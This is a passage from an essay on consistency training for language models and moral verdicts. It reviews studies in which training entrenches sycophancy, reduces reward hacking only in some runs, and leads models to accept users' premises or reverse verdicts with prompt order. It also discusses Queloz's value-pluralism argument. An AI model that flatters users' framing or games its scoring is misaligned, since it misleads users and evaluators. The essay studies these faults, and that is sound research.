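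De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to accept the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. This would also explain why adding examples to the prompt made the model the most consistent across orders but also much more accepting of the user's framing. If someone asks how to make their selfish sister apologise, a decisive model may accept that the sister was selfish and explain how.

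The experiment rewarded arguments that the model preferred, not consistent verdicts, so the greater consistency in verdicts was a side effect. The model became less consistent at judging arguments. After training, its preference between two human-written arguments changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

The researchers tested only one small model and trained each version once. They trained another version on invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels, and a third with training that also adjusted the model's private reasoning. Both again became more consistent across orders but no less sycophantic, so the result is probably not due to chance in one training run. A larger model might still respond differently.

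### How a model becomes consistently wrong

Consistency training can raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answer the model already tends to give. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas, each with a right answer. It gives the right verdict 90% of the time on 40 of them and 40% of the time on the other 60, so its overall accuracy is 60%. If training makes it always give its most common verdict on each dilemma, it will never contradict itself, but its accuracy will fall to 40%. If it had started out right 60% of the time on the harder 60, the same training would have raised its accuracy from 72% to 100%.

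Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a similar pattern for faults other than bad moral judgment. They gave open-weight models one of several faults, then trained them with seven methods that encourage a model to agree with itself. Training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs. It reduced sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse.

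Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable the faults were. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed the same pattern of praise and agreement, whereas the reward hacking varied widely. When a model learns from its own answers, a fault that appears in most of them can grow stronger. The danger seems smaller for ordinary chatbots, since consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in models without chatbot training but had almost no average effect in models with it.

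The method works better when a model's usual answers are sound. Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's unsupported opinion. They found that this made the models more resistant to sycophancy and to attempts to bypass their safety rules.

Consistency training can teach a model to ignore people who are right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four versions of this training on two small models, using multiple-choice questions. The training reduced the influence of hints such as "I believe the answer is B" about as much when B was correct as when it was wrong.

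This is a drawback if users are often right, though the hints contained no evidence, and a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling good hints from bad ones. It would be worse if the model also stopped responding to reasons. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, but they cite studies in which suppressing sycophancy made models worse at changing an answer when a user gave good reasons. A morally relevant difference between two cases is such a reason.

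### Whether moral truths form a system

A developer might also want a model to judge every case by the same moral theory. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried this with prompts rather than training, asking six OpenAI models to reason in steps about 100 scenarios. The models matched the expected moral answers 60.8% of the time when they could draw on any ethical framework, and 53.4% of the time when they were limited to one.

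That is weak evidence against any particular theory. The 53.4% is an average over five frameworks, so it could hide one good framework among worse ones. The benchmarks' expected answers also largely reflect common opinion, so a model that applied a correct but unpopular theory would score badly. When the models answered without set steps, restricting them to one framework made no difference.

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz gives a more basic reason to doubt that moral judgments should all fit together. The paper starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things are connected and lies don't fit with them. This is plausible for geography, where a model can use some truths to fill gaps in its knowledge and correct errors. If it knows that Paris is west of Prague, for example, it can infer that Prague is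 east of Paris.

Queloz argues that truths about values may not form such a system. The argument draws on value pluralism, the view that several basic values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality, can't be reduced to one. Pluralists hold that these values sometimes conflict in ways that better factual information wouldn't resolve. They also hold that there is no common unit for comparing the values and no general rule for ranking them.

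On this view, moral values can conflict without either being mistaken. By contrast, if two of someone's beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be false, and the person should become less confident in both until they find the error. When honesty supports telling a friend a painful truth and kindness opposes it, the person has to judge which value matters more in that case. The value they override still matters, which is why they may feel regret or owe the friend an apology.

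If Queloz is right, a model can't rely on consistency to fill gaps in its moral training data as it can with geography. Removing conflicts from that data could even make the model's picture of morality less accurate. Utilitarians would reject the argument because they think a single value, well-being, settles such conflicts. Kantians who think duties only appear to conflict would reject it too.

Pluralism, if true, is a stronger argument against inferring one moral truth from another than against avoiding contradictions. Honesty and kindness can conflict in a particular case without contradicting each other. But even if honesty outweighs kindness in one case, a model may not be able to infer which should outweigh the other in the next. This would limit a method like Betz and Richardson's, in which a model revises its beliefs by drawing inferences from them.

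Training a model to be consistent risks removing real moral conflicts, as one of Betz and Richardson's own examples of inconsistency illustrates. Delphi, an earlier model built to give moral verdicts, judged it wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog could survive, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and wrong to let both die. Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas could consistently accept all three verdicts. If that person is right, training Delphi to give up one of them would make it less accurate.

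### Opposite verdicts on the same case

Conflicting values don't justify a model calling the same act permissible in one conversation and wrong in another when nothing relevant has changed. Queloz accepts that people can have good reasons for letting one value prevail in a particular situation. But if kindness outweighs honesty when a user lists lying as the first option, it still does when lying is the second, so pluralism doesn't justify the reversals that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured.

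Some choices have no single best answer. Queloz discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Careers in philosophy and consulting might be an example. A model could reasonably suggest philosophy to one person and consulting to another, particularly if they care about different things. But it should not tell one person that consulting is morally acceptable and tell another in the same position that it is wrong.

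The same is true of a genuine dilemma, in which every option is wrong. A model that treated Delphi's case as such a dilemma should answer each time that hurting the cat is wrong, and it would give the same answer about the alternatives.

A developer could therefore reward a model for keeping its verdict when only the order or wording changes, while letting it say that two values conflict. The developer could adapt Irpan and colleagues' method for this, but would need to test it on moral cases with well-established answers, including some that the model usually gets wrong.
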